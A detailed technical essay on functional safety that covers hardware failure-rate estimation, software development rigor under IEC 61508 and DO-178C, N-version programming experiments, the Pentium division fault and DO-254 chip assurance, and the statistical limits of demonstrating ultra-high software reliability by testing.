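Functional safety often requires 70% confidence, according to Electronic Design, and this is the usual figure for hardware calculations under IEC 61508. Using the 90% of Route 2H instead almost doubles the upper bound on the failure rate when the record has no failures, but raises it much less after 20 failures.

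A plant with 50 pressure sensors would take 23 years to accumulate ten million hours. Five years without a failure would give only 2.2 × 10⁶ hours and a 70% bound of 5.5 × 10⁻⁷, slightly above the rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ already assumed for the vessel's sensor. The engineer can improve the estimate by combining the plant's record with outside data, as SR-332 allows for electronics. If the engineer gives the assumed rate the same weight as a record of two failures in 4 × 10⁶ hours, adding the plant's own hours gives 2/(6.2 × 10⁶) = 3.2 × 10⁻⁷. The result depends on that weight, which is a matter of judgement.

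Chipmakers collect hours faster by heating the chips. In the life test that Electronic Design describes, they run for 1,000 hours at 125 °C, and the Arrhenius equation converts this into time at 55 °C:

acceleration = exp[(Ea/k)(1/T use − 1/T test)].

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, the temperatures are in kelvin, and the activation energy Ea measures how strongly heat speeds up the failure mechanism. With the usual value of 0.7 electronvolts, the acceleration is 78, so 130 chips accumulate the equivalent of 10⁷ hours in six weeks. If the mechanism that matters has an activation energy of 0.5 electronvolts, the acceleration is only 22 and the bound on the failure rate is 3.5 times higher. The engineer also learns little from the test about the package and nothing about voltage surges in a real installation.

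None of these confidence levels accounts for missing reports or different operating conditions. If technicians recorded only half of the valve failures, the true rate is about double the estimate, and a 95% bound calculated from the incomplete records will probably be too low.

### How predictable random hardware failures are

IEC 61508's claim that random hardware failures occur at predictable rates holds up well for a large group of similar devices in similar service, with complete records. After 20 failures, the 90% upper bound on the failure rate is only about 35% above the simple estimate. The claim is much weaker for a new device whose rates come from a handbook. For the 14 products that Peter and colleagues list, the most optimistic and most pessimistic predictions are more than a factor of 20 apart, while a SIL band spans a factor of 10.

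Predictability depends mainly on the records and the stability of the conditions, and less on the kind of failure, as with the undersized capacitors.

An error in a component's failure rate matters more when that component contributes more to the total. With two sensors, the vessel's shutdown has a PFDavg of 3.7 × 10⁻³, of which the logic unit contributes 0.1 × 10⁻³ and the valve 3.5 × 10⁻³. If the logic unit's true rate is ten times the assumed rate, the total is 4.6 × 10⁻³, which still meets the limit of 5 × 10⁻³. If the valve's true rate is 40% higher than assumed, the total is 5.1 × 10⁻³, which exceeds the limit. The plant therefore needs good field data on its valves, but can use a poor handbook estimate for its electronics.

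## Controlling software faults by development rigor

No handbook gives a failure rate for the program in the vessel's logic unit, so the standards instead specify the tasks its developers must complete for the required safety level.

### From a level to a list of tasks

Part 3 of IEC 61508 lists software techniques in tables with a column for each SIL. R means "recommended" and HR means "highly recommended". A team may leave out an HR technique only if it gives a reason that the assessor accepts. For example, formal methods, which use mathematics to specify a program or prove properties of it, have no recommendation at SIL 1, R at SIL 2 and SIL 3, and HR at SIL 4.

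Avionics developers work to DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. It sets objectives instead of techniques. An objective is a result the developer has to demonstrate, such as code that complies with its requirements. Some objectives require independence, meaning someone other than the author has to check the work.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence |
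|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

The required level of development rigor depends on what the software could do to the aircraft. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* points out that a function can fail by stopping, malfunctioning, or doing something unintended. An autopilot that could push the nose down may therefore need a higher level than one that could only switch itself off.

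Most of the extra objectives come between levels D and C. Above level C, the main change is that more objectives require independence, meaning that someone other than the developer does the checking. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but it requires independence for 12 more objectives than level B does. The two new objectives concern test coverage and machine code that cannot be traced to the source code.

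### Test coverage across the levels

Structural coverage measures how much of a program's code a set of tests has exercised. Suppose the shutdown program closes the valve if sensors 1 and 2 both read high, or if an operator presses a button. A tester could run four tests:

| Test | Sensor 1 high | Sensor 2 high | Button pressed | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Close |
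| 2 | No | Yes | No | Stay open |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Stay open |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Close |

Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once, and test 1 is enough to run the one that closes the valve. Decision coverage, also called branch coverage, requires the whole condition to come out both true and false, so it needs a second test. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires showing that each input can change the result by itself. Tests 1 and 2 show this for sensor 1, tests 1 and 3 for sensor 2, and tests 3 and 4 for the button.

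Suppose the programmer typed "or" where the first "and" should be, so that one high sensor closes the valve. Test 1 still passes, and so does a test with all three inputs off. Those two tests give full decision coverage and miss the mistake, but tests 2 and 3 expose it.

*Dr. Dobb's' *Detecting Bugs in Safety-Critical Code** gives the coverage that DO-178B, the previous edition, required at its top three levels, and DO-178C kept the same scheme. IEC 61508 has a similar progression:

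| Full coverage of | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | DO-178C levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | R | HR | HR | HR | A, B, C |
| Decisions | R | R | HR | HR | A, B |
| MC/DC | R | R | R | HR | A |

A program can still contain many faults after its tests reach full coverage. If the program's limit is 12 bar instead of 10 and the tests use only 5 and 15 bar, they can reach full MC/DC and all pass. Testing just above and below 10 bar, which IEC 61508 lists as a separate technique, would catch the fault. If the specification itself has the wrong limit, tests derived from it will also pass.

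### Why a level does not give a failure rate

A SIL 4 function that runs continuously has a target between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 4 also requires the strictest software methods. Using those methods does not show that a program meets the target, though people often conclude that it does. *Introduction to DO-178C*, from Rapita Systems, a company that sells software verification tools, explains that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors. Rapita's *DO-178C Guidance* makes that conclusion easy to draw because it prints a failure rate beside the number of objectives for each level, but those rates are targets for failure conditions of the aircraft's systems.

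DO-178C states that developing software to a given software level does not assign it a failure rate, and that a safety assessment cannot use the level as it would use a hardware failure rate. IEC 61508 has no figures for how much each technique reduces failures, so nobody can derive a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour from the completed tables of techniques. That would require failure records from many programs developed to each SIL, and the records for SIL 4 would have to cover hundreds of millions of hours of operation.

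A single obscure fault can exceed such a target. *Experience with static analysis* (Stroud, 2026), a talk about checking software in systems that already have safety certificates, describes a timer fault in a mature process automation system. The program copies a 32-bit clock in two 16-bit halves. If the clock rolls over between the two steps, the copied start time is about 65 seconds in the future. This can happen only during a 100-nanosecond window every 65.5 seconds. At one reading per second, the fault causes an error about once in 20.8 years, or 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour. If that error were dangerous, it alone would put a continuous function in the SIL 1 band. Tests would almost certainly run the faulty line without triggering the error, and the coverage report would show the line as covered.

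### Copies and independently written versions

A second sensor protects against random breakdowns, but a second copy of the shutdown program doesn't protect against design faults, because both copies have the same ones. At plant A, two copies would still fail on 0.2% of demands.

N-version programming tries to avoid this problem by having separate teams write programs from the same specification. A voter then compares the outputs and takes the majority. If two programs each failed on 0.002 of demands and their failures were independent, both would fail on only 4 × 10⁻⁶ of demands. By the mid-1980s, engineers had put pairs of different programs in the Airbus A310's flap controls and in Swedish railway signalling, where a disagreement turned the signals red.

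Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more and compared their outputs with those of a carefully checked 28th program.

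Six of the programs never failed, and the programs' average failure rate was 0.0007 per test. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level.

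Some programmers had made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a line, considered only one of the two possible angles, 0° and 180°. The common faults occurred at both universities, so they were not only the result of something shared by students at one of them.

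Programs can also fail together without sharing a mistake, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Eckhardt and Lee had modelled this in 1985. Let θ(x) be the fraction of programmers whose program would fail on input x, and p(x) the probability of that input. Two programs written with no contact between the programmers both fail with probability

Σ p(x) θ(x)².

Suppose 1% of demands on the vessel are difficult and 10% of programmers get those wrong, while everybody gets the rest right. An average program then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of demands. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 10⁻⁶ of demands. The formula instead gives 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴, a hundred times more, even though the programmers worked independently.

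### The dispute over diverse software

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had tested casual classroom programming, and said a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In a later UCLA experiment with six versions, the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these were identical.

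In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not show whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make them fail on the same input. The UCLA group had published no failure rates for its six versions and had not tested whether they failed independently. A NASA experiment with 20 versions did both, and its results also contradicted independence. The NASA result is the most persuasive part of the reply because, by Knight and Leveson's account, NASA's development method was close to UCLA's.

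One of the former students, Mark Joseph, also argued that a voting system gives a wrong output only if a majority make the same error. If they make different errors, the voter can at least detect the disagreement. This is a fair point for a system that can stop safely, like the railway signals. It is little help for the vessel, where the only outputs are "close" and "stay open", so two programs that wrongly keep the valve open give the same output.

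The data support a moderate view of diversity. Groups of three of the 1986 programs had an average failure rate of 0.00004, about 17 times lower than a single program's. If the programs had failed independently, it would have been more than 600 times lower. In the NASA experiment, going from one version to three cut the failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002, a factor of 30. Knight and Leveson claimed only that predictions which assume independence can be far too optimistic, not that N-version programming was useless. Michael Lyu, another of the critics, still treated the matter as unsettled in 2005, when he, Cai and Vouk called fault correlation a "debatable topic" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

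The 1986 experiment covered one problem, the programs had at most 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year's work experience. An earlier project had also cleaned up the specification, so the results include hardly any of the specification mistakes that every version would inherit. No one compared three versions with one version that received three times the effort, the choice facing a plant with a fixed budget. That comparison may become less important. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Versions from the same model could easily share more mistakes than versions from 27 students, though.

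### Evidence on whether rigor works

The HSE study of 34 control-system incidents shows the stages at which faults were introduced. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* lists the primary causes as specification (44%), changes after commissioning (20%), design and implementation (15%), operation and maintenance (15%), and installation and commissioning (6%). HSE's *Out of control* (2003) kept the 1995 edition's analysis unchanged and maintained that its lessons still applied.

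These figures are a good argument for careful specification and control of changes. They also suggest that checking code against its specification, however thoroughly, addresses a fairly small share of the problem. But the study has no comparison group, so the percentages could be the same even if rigorous and careless projects had incidents equally often. Giving each incident one primary cause also hides cases where a better review or test would have caught a bad specification.

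A more direct test is to compare code written to different levels. QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, did this with the software of the C-130J, a Lockheed military transport aircraft. Using static analysis, which examines code without running it, QinetiQ found no statistically significant difference in residual errors between level A and level B code. Martyn Thomas cited the analysis on a system-safety mailing list as evidence that code can have very high defect densities even after MC/DC testing.

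Daniels (2019), in *Thorough Test Suite?*, replied that the static analysis could not support that conclusion. He had done some of it himself, and because of schedule pressure his team had examined the code before anyone tested it. This also undermines the comparison between levels A and B, because level A mainly adds MC/DC testing, and an analysis of untested code cannot detect the benefit of testing.

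The counts are also hard to interpret. According to another message in *Thorough Test Suite?*, the analysts used about seven categories of anomaly, from defects that could cause catastrophic failure to spelling mistakes in documents. The worst program had one anomaly for every two lines of code. Its design did not match its requirements, and Lockheed replaced it with another supplier's software. The best program had one anomaly per 250 lines. Its developers had specified it formally, written it in SPARK (a programming language designed for mathematical proof), and verified it with proof tools.

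That 125-fold difference is encouraging for formal methods, but different people wrote the two programs for different purposes, and one program was never installed on an aircraft. A fair comparison would need several teams at each level working from the same specification, with the analysis done after testing. It would also need to measure failures in use, not only count anomalies.

In Stroud's mature process automation system, an analysis tool produced 2,462 findings, which reviewers reduced to eight significant issues, six of them race conditions. The code has about 120,000 lines, so this is 0.07 issues per thousand lines. Stroud quotes McDermid and Kelly's 2006 estimate that one fault per thousand lines is world class and fewer than 0.1 is exceptional. The system's rate falls below 0.1, but the tool searched for only eight kinds of defect and could not find a missing requirement. Without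 a similar system built less carefully, there is also no way to tell how much of the quality came from rigor and how much from years of use and repair.

### Judgement by committee

One criticism of the tables is that they record what committees agreed on. In February 2025 the IEC circulated a draft third edition of Part 3 of *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) and gave national committees until May to vote on it. In the draft, the guide to selecting techniques is still a binding annex. A vote can show that experienced engineers consider a technique worthwhile, but not that the SIL 3 methods leave a tenth as many dangerous failures as the SIL 2 methods.

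A related problem is that DO-178C does not explain why meeting its objectives should make software safe enough. NASA ran the Explicate '78 project to write out the document's implicit argument. An explicit argument lets critics see which steps have evidence behind them, but it does not supply the missing evidence.

The committees' best defence is that they had nothing better to use, because aircraft needed software before anyone could measure the effect of each technique. Reviews, independent checks and tests also find real faults, so it would be unreasonable to drop them until somebody has measured exactly how much they help. These are good reasons to require the work, but they don't support a claim that the finished program has a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

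The lack of a measured result also makes it hard to replace the listed methods. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, from the European aviation regulator EASA, allows a developer to use a different method if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety. Neither method has a measured failure rate, so the developer and the regulator have to judge whether the two are equivalent.

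## Controlling design faults in complex chips

The program in the vessel's logic unit runs on a processor, and engineers design processors much as they write programs. They describe the circuit in a hardware description language (HDL), and software tools turn the description into logic gates and then into a physical layout. A mistake in the HDL ends up in every chip the factory makes. A chip with millions of gates has far too many combinations of inputs and internal states to test them all. Aviation regulators therefore control design faults in chips as they control software faults, by requiring rigorous development.

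### The Pentium division fault

In 1993 Intel released the Pentium processor, which divided numbers faster than its predecessor, the 486. The next year Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College, noticed errors in his work on prime numbers. According to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), three Pentium computers got 1/824633702441 wrong, while his older computers got it right.

The Pentium uses a version of long division in base 4. At each step it looks up the next digit of the answer in a table of 2,048 entries, using the leading bits of the divisor and of the remainder so far. The digits run from −2 to 2, so if one digit is slightly too large, a negative one can correct it at the next step. But five entries contained 0 instead of 2, and the method can't recover from an error of that size.

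Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, works through a limiting case with a divisor of 1.125 and a remainder of 3. With the correct digit, the chip subtracts 2 × 1.125 to leave 0.75, then multiplies by 4 for the next step and gets 3. With the faulty entry, it goes wrong as follows:

1. The table gives 0, so the chip subtracts nothing and multiplies 3 by 4 to get 12.
2. The register can only represent numbers from −8 to just under 8, so the chip reads 12 as −4.
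3. That value is outside the working part of the table, so the chip again subtracts nothing and multiplies by 4.
4. The result is −16, which the chip reads as 0. The whole remainder has vanished.

The size of the final error depends on how early this happens. In one of the worst cases, 4195835/3145727, the answer should be 1.33382 and the Pentium gives about 1.33374.

The Pentium division fault affects about one in 9 billion divisions of random numbers, because the chip reaches a bad entry in its lookup table only after an unlikely series of steps. Intel estimated that a typical user would encounter the fault once every 27,000 years. IBM estimated that it could affect customers every few days and stopped shipping Pentium computers. *Intel's $475 million error* mostly supports Intel's position and suggests that IBM chose numbers likely to trigger the fault.

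Real data are not random, though. When Pratt took whole numbers below 100, subtracted one millionth from each and divided the results by one another, one division in 400 had a relative error of at least one in a million. That is over 20 million times the rate for random numbers. As with the shutdown program at plants A and B, the failure rate depends on the operational profile.

By the three sorting questions, this was clearly a systematic fault, because nothing had degraded, a design change fixed the problem, and every copy of the chip failed on the same numbers. Intel eventually offered to replace all the faulty chips, at a cost of $475 million.

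### Why testing missed it

A Pentium performs 9 billion divisions in 75 minutes, or two million a second, according to Pratt's figures. At that speed, testing the division instruction alone on every pair of single-precision numbers (which have about seven decimal digits) would take just over a year, even if differences of sign and scale were ignored. Doing the same for double-precision numbers, which have about 16 digits, would take 3 × 10¹⁷ years.

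Random testing would have been more likely to expose the Pentium's division fault. A Pentium dividing random numbers for five hours had a 98% chance of making at least one error, and a 486 could have checked the answers. But chip designers want to find mistakes before manufacturing begins, when they can test only simulations, which run far more slowly than real chips.

Pratt thinks the engineers believed the five entries were unreachable. Engineers don't write tests for cases they think can't happen, so planned tests can miss a fault that random ones would find. He also warns that checking a proof by hand creates false confidence. That may be good advice, but it is unclear whether Intel relied on such a proof. Robert Colwell, who designed a later Intel processor, wrote that engineers had shrunk the table because they relied on a faulty proof. *Intel's $475 million error* rejects his account,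 partly because he said the table came from the 486, which had no such table.

Intel blamed a script that left out entries when it copied the table into the chip. *Intel's $475 million error* reconstructs the table by examining the chip's transistors under a microscope, and finds 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless. The missing entries follow an incorrectly calculated boundary. Pratt had suspected the same mistake from the pattern of wrong answers.

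A mathematical mistake is therefore the more likely cause. It is also harder to catch, because comparing the chip with the intended table would expose a copying error but not a mistake in the table itself.

Intel filled in the missing entries and also put a 2 in every unused entry next to the faulty boundary and beyond, so the exact position of the boundary no longer mattered. The new table also needed 74 rows of circuitry instead of 112.

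### DO-254 step by step

The main aviation document for chip design is DO-254, which RTCA published in April 2000. Its European equivalent is ED-80. Cadence, which sells chip design software, sets out the order of the work. For a chip that helps to move an airliner's control surfaces, it would go roughly like this:

1. The developer writes a plan that states the chip's design assurance level (DAL) and whether the chip is simple or complex.
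2. Engineers write down what the chip has to do, including its response times and its behavior when inputs are missing.
3. They produce a conceptual design, which divides the chip into blocks.
4. They write the detailed design in HDL.
5. Software tools convert the HDL into a physical chip or into a file that programs one.
6. The developer hands the design over for production, with instructions for reproducing it exactly.

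Schäbe lists the subjects that the requirements should cover under DO-254, including safety, performance, failure rates, maintenance, testability and storage. But he notes that DO-254 lacks the general rules found in other standards for writing a good specification, such as making it clear and complete.

Verification runs alongside the design work. Engineers derive each test from a requirement and record the link, a practice called traceability. They can then use these records to find requirements that have no test and parts of the design that don't correspond to any requirement.

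A chip counts as simple only if tests and analyses can show that it works correctly under all foreseeable conditions. A circuit with ten on/off inputs and no memory has 1,024 input combinations, and a tester can try them all. Adding 64 bits of memory gives it up to 1.8 × 10¹⁹ internal states. *Best Practices for Airborne Electronic Hardware Design Assurance* (2022), from the US Federal Aviation Administration, states that a chip with complex functions remains complex even if a mathematical tool has verified it exhaustively. Such a tool checks only the properties that somebody thought to specify.

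### Extra work at levels A and B

The regulators have since supplemented DO-254. The European regulator did so in EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020), and the US one in the FAA's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022), numbered AC 20-152A. The demands in the US document increase with the level:

| Task | Level C | Levels A and B |
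|---|---|---|
| Checking that requirements are correct and complete | Required | Required, by someone independent |
| Reviewing the detailed design | Against the design standards | Also against the requirements and the conceptual design |
| Abnormal and boundary conditions | No specific objective | Requirements must define the expected behavior |
| Analysing the internal logic | No specific objective | Required, for example by measuring HDL coverage |

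HDL coverage is structural coverage applied to simulations of a chip. The FAA suggests covering statements, branches and conditions, as well as every state and transition of the chip's state machines, which are circuits that move between a fixed set of states such as "waiting" and "closing".

The FAA says that this does not measure whether the tests themselves are complete, and the Pentium shows why. The missing entries had no circuitry of their own, so simulations could have exercised every row of the table without revealing that any were missing. The FAA asks for a justification where simulations leave something uncovered, but an engineer who wrongly believed a case was unreachable would probably give that as the justification. Independent review of the requirements is a better defence, because a second person might calculate the boundary differently.

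### What AC and AMC 20-152A changed

The FAA's 2005 advisory circular, *RTCA, Inc., Document RTCA/DO-254, Design Assurance Guidance for Airborne Electronic Hardware*, applied only to complex custom chips. Its replacement, AC 20-152A, also covers simple custom chips, bought-in design blocks, commercial chips and the circuit boards that carry complex ones. It applies to levels A to C but does not cover radiation-induced bit flips.

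For custom chips, the FAA fills several gaps in DO-254. Under DO-254, developers should validate derived requirements, the ones engineers add during design. The FAA extends this to all of a chip's requirements. It also asks developers to check signal timing across the full range of temperature, supply voltage and manufacturing variation, since a circuit that works at 20 °C may be too slow at 100 °C.

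Chip designers often buy ready-made blocks, such as a network interface, and most suppliers do not develop them to aviation standards. The FAA asks the buyer to assess the supplier's documentation, verification, list of known errors and record of use, and to make up for anything missing with further work under DO-254. The buyer then has to verify the block itself, the version that the design tools produce from it, and its connections to the rest of the chip.

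In the FAA's example of strong evidence, many customers have used a communications block for more than two years, and the block has a stable design, a list of known errors and tests against the communications standard. In its example of weak evidence, the block is new, it comes from a new company that offers no support, and the buyer may be the first user. The FAA acknowledges that relevant service experience can be hard to show, especially for blocks supplied as HDL, because each buyer's tools turn the code into a different circuit.

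### Commercial processors

The developer of a flight computer usually buys its processor, and the manufacturer rarely shares the design data. Without that data, the developer can't review the HDL, trace it to requirements or measure its coverage. Many functions also sit inside one package, where nobody can test the connections between them. The FAA calls it impractical to verify every possible configuration of a complex commercial chip.

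One substitute is the manufacturer's errata list, which describes known faults. The FAA asks the developer to find the errata that matter for the intended use and to verify a workaround for each. Terje Mathisen and Cleve Moler devised a fairly neat workaround for the Pentium fault. Before each division, a program checks whether the divisor is at risk. If it is, the program multiplies the dividend and divisor by the same constant, which leaves the answer unchanged but avoids the bad entries. The check is quick because every divisor at risk has six consecutive ones in fixed positions, as *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman, 1997) proves. By Pratt's figures, only about one random divisor in 200 needs the correction.

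Checking a chip's errata works only for faults that the manufacturer has published. Intel found the Pentium division fault in tests in May 1994 and corrected the design without announcing the fault. It considered the fault too trivial to list as an erratum, so a developer who read the errata that summer would not have learned about it.

The FAA also asks developers at levels A and B to consider how mature a chip is, since the risk of unexpected behavior falls as more people use it and its errata become known. This reasoning is sound for faults that stop a computer, because users notice and complain, but weaker for faults that slightly change a number. Only Nicely appears to have noticed the Pentium fault in use, more than a year after the chip's release.

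The remaining option is to control design faults through the architecture of the system. Nicely discovered the Pentium fault by comparing different processors, and a safety system can make the same comparison continuously. The vessel's logic unit could calculate the pressure on two processors of different design and close the valve if the results differ. Two Pentiums would not reveal the fault, because both would give the same wrong answer. As with diverse software, the comparison would not detect a mistake in the shared specification.

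Developers at levels A and B must also show that a chip's unused functions can't disturb the ones in use, and plan for accidental changes to critical settings. Even a chip without a design fault can fail if somebody configures it wrongly.

### How common design faults are

Intel's 1995 errata list for the Pentium had 21 entries, including the division fault. In 1997 engineers found a fault missing from the list, an instruction sequence that locked up the processor until somebody restarted it. An operating system update solved the problem. As with software, the number of faults is also a poor measure of how often the chip fails.

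These examples come from one old processor, so they can't give a general fault rate. But they show that design faults can remain in chips that an experienced company has tested and sold in large numbers. Manufacturers have since made such faults easier to correct. The Pentium's microcode, the built-in instructions that control its circuits, was permanent. From 1995, Intel's Pentium Pro could load small microcode corrections each time it started.

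The FAA accepts microcode as part of the chip if the manufacturer has tested the two together. If an aircraft developer modifies the microcode, even to correct a fault, the developer has to justify the modified version separately.

### Cores that silently miscalculate

Some early Intel 386 processors got 32-bit multiplications wrong at particular combinations of temperature, voltage and clock speed. This was a design fault, because the layout left too little electrical margin, but only some of the chips failed. Intel tested the chips and sold the ones that failed for 16-bit software only.

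Since 2021, Google, Meta and Alibaba have reported another mixed case. A processor core, one of several processing units on a modern chip, can have a physical defect that makes it miscalculate on particular data without raising an error. The defective core fails repeatably, like a core with a design fault, but other cores of the same design do the same calculation correctly.

| | Same core, same data | Another copy, same data | Defence |
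|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium division fault | Wrong again | Wrong | A different design or a software workaround |
| Defective core | Usually wrong again | Right | Another core |
| Radiation-induced bit flip | Usually right | Right | A retry or another copy |

Under IEC 61508, a factory defect suggests a systematic failure, as with the bad batch of sensors, while a core that degraded in use has failed at random. This difference hardly matters when choosing a defence, because replacing the core with an identical one will probably fix the problem either way. It therefore makes sense to count such defects in the hardware failure rate.

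The usual calculation can still mislead. Suppose one logic unit in 1,000 has a defective core that gives a wrong response to 1% of demands. The average probability of failure on demand across all plants is 10⁻⁵, which looks negligible. But a plant with a defective unit has a probability of 10⁻², twice the vessel's limit.

Proof tests may also miss the defect. A test at ten different pressures has about a 10% chance of exposing it. If the technician uses the same ten pressures every year, the later tests add almost nothing, because the core will process those pressures correctly again. Using ten new pressures each year would raise the chance to about 63% over ten years.

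Manufacturers can remove some weak chips by burn-in, running new ones under stress so that early failures happen before sale. Schäbe notes that IEC 61508 requires burn-in at SIL 3 and SIL 4 but that DO-254 doesn't mention it. Burn-in will miss a defective core unless the tests include data that trigger the fault.

### The new semiconductor part of IEC 61508

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has about 27 pages on semiconductors, spread across its seven parts. In Edition 3, the IEC is moving the material in Part 2, including two annexes and the V-model for semiconductor development, to a new Part 2-1. The V-model pairs each design stage with a stage of testing. According to exida, the new part has over 100 pages and should appear in late 2026 or early 2027. It will be binding and will also cover analog and mixed-signal chips. The IEC excludes simple devices such as transistors and diodes, whose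 failure modes are easy to recognise.

Part 2-1 also covers two techniques that could catch a defective core. A software test library runs calculations with known answers while the system is in service. It finds a defect only if the defect affects one of those calculations. Coded processing checks the system's real calculations. For example, a program could multiply every number by 7 before using it, so that 3 + 4 becomes 21 + 28. If the core returns 50, which isn't a multiple of 7, the program detects the error. A wrong answer of 56 would pass, so practical codes use much larger multipliers.

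The new part divides semiconductors into classes 0, 1 and 2. Class 0 covers standard chips, and exida says the text clarifies the restrictions on using them in a safety system. Those restrictions could affect the choice of processor for the vessel's logic unit.

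## Estimating software failure probability from tests and operation

An engineer can estimate a program's probability of failure by testing it on the kinds of demand it will meet and counting the failures. With two sensors, the hardware of the vessel's shutdown system has a PFDavg of 3.7 × 10⁻³. The owner's limit is 5 × 10⁻³, which leaves 1.3 × 10⁻³ for the software, so the owner would like to show that the program's probability of failure on a randomly chosen demand (pfd) is below 10⁻³.

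### The number of tests

A test team would go about it like this:

1. It works out the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of demand will occur at the plant.
2. It draws demands at random from that profile, so common ones turn up often and rare ones seldom.
3. It feeds each demand to the program through a simulator that imitates the sensors, and restarts the program afterwards.
4. It checks whether each response was right.
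5. If nothing has failed after a number of tests chosen in advance, it states an upper limit on the pfd, with a confidence level.

A program with a pfd of p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For confidence C, the team wants a program that bad to pass by luck with probability 1 − C at most. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C gives

n = ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − p).

For p = 10⁻³ and C = 99%, this is 4.605/0.0010005 = 4,602.9, so the team needs 4,603 tests.

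| Limit on the pfd | Tests without failure, 95% confidence | Tests without failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The vessel has one real demand every ten years, so waiting for 4,603 real demands would take 46,000 years. If each simulated demand takes ten minutes, the same number of tests takes 32 days.

99% confidence means that a program with a pfd of 10⁻³ or worse had at most a 1% chance of passing, which is different from a 99% probability that the pfd is below 10⁻³. To get a probability for the pfd itself, the team has to state what it believed before the tests. If it thought every pfd from 0 to 1 equally likely, 4,602 passes make the probability 99%, so the two interpretations give nearly the same result.

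### Very low failure rates

For software that runs continuously, showing a failure rate below λ per hour with confidence C takes −ln(1 − C)/λ failure-free hours, as with hardware records. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour at 99% confidence takes 4.6 × 10⁹ hours, or 525,000 years. At the same confidence, the least strict limit for SIL 4, 10⁻⁸ per hour, takes 52,500 years.

In 1993 two pairs of researchers separately concluded that testing could not confirm the very low failure rates required of life-critical software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers a flight computer whose maximum allowed probability of failure on a ten-hour mission is 10⁻⁹. If a computer just met that limit, testers would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to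 114 years, but few projects can afford more than ten.

Testing takes so long partly because a flight computer handles about ten inputs a second and must get every one right. Butler and Finelli calculated that 16 days of testing could show that a system with one input a month met the same target, if each test took a tenth of a second. They considered this optimistic because slow systems usually do more work per input and someone has to check the answers.

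The vessel's shutdown is a slow system of this kind. With one demand in ten years, failing less than once in 10⁹ hours corresponds to a pfd of 8.8 × 10⁻⁵. Demonstrating this takes about 52,600 tests, or a year of testing at ten minutes each. Testing is therefore much more feasible for functions that seldom act. Daniels and Tudor note that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, although Part 7 states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The recommendation makes sense for a SIL 4 function that acts on demand, but a team can't run enough tests to show that a continuous function meets its target.

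### What a failure-free record promises

The other 1993 paper takes a Bayesian approach, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, first imagined an observer who considers all values of λ equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, the observer's probability density for λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging e^(−λt), the chance of surviving another t hours, over that density gives

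P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t).

A program that has run for a year without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another year, and one chance in 11 of lasting another ten.

This starting belief is pessimistic, because it makes a rate between one and two failures an hour as likely as a rate between zero and one. Littlewood and Strigini admit that it is rather unrealistic, so they also worked backwards. They asked what an observer must have believed beforehand to give a program an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, after seeing it do so for 1,000. In one solution, the observer put that chance at 46% before the test, which raised it by four percentage points.

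A good record in earlier projects doesn't justify such a strong starting belief either. If n earlier projects all met the target and the observer began with no opinion, the expected probability that the next project will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 92%, leaving an 8% chance of missing the target. Even this figure assumes the observer knows that the earlier projects met the target.

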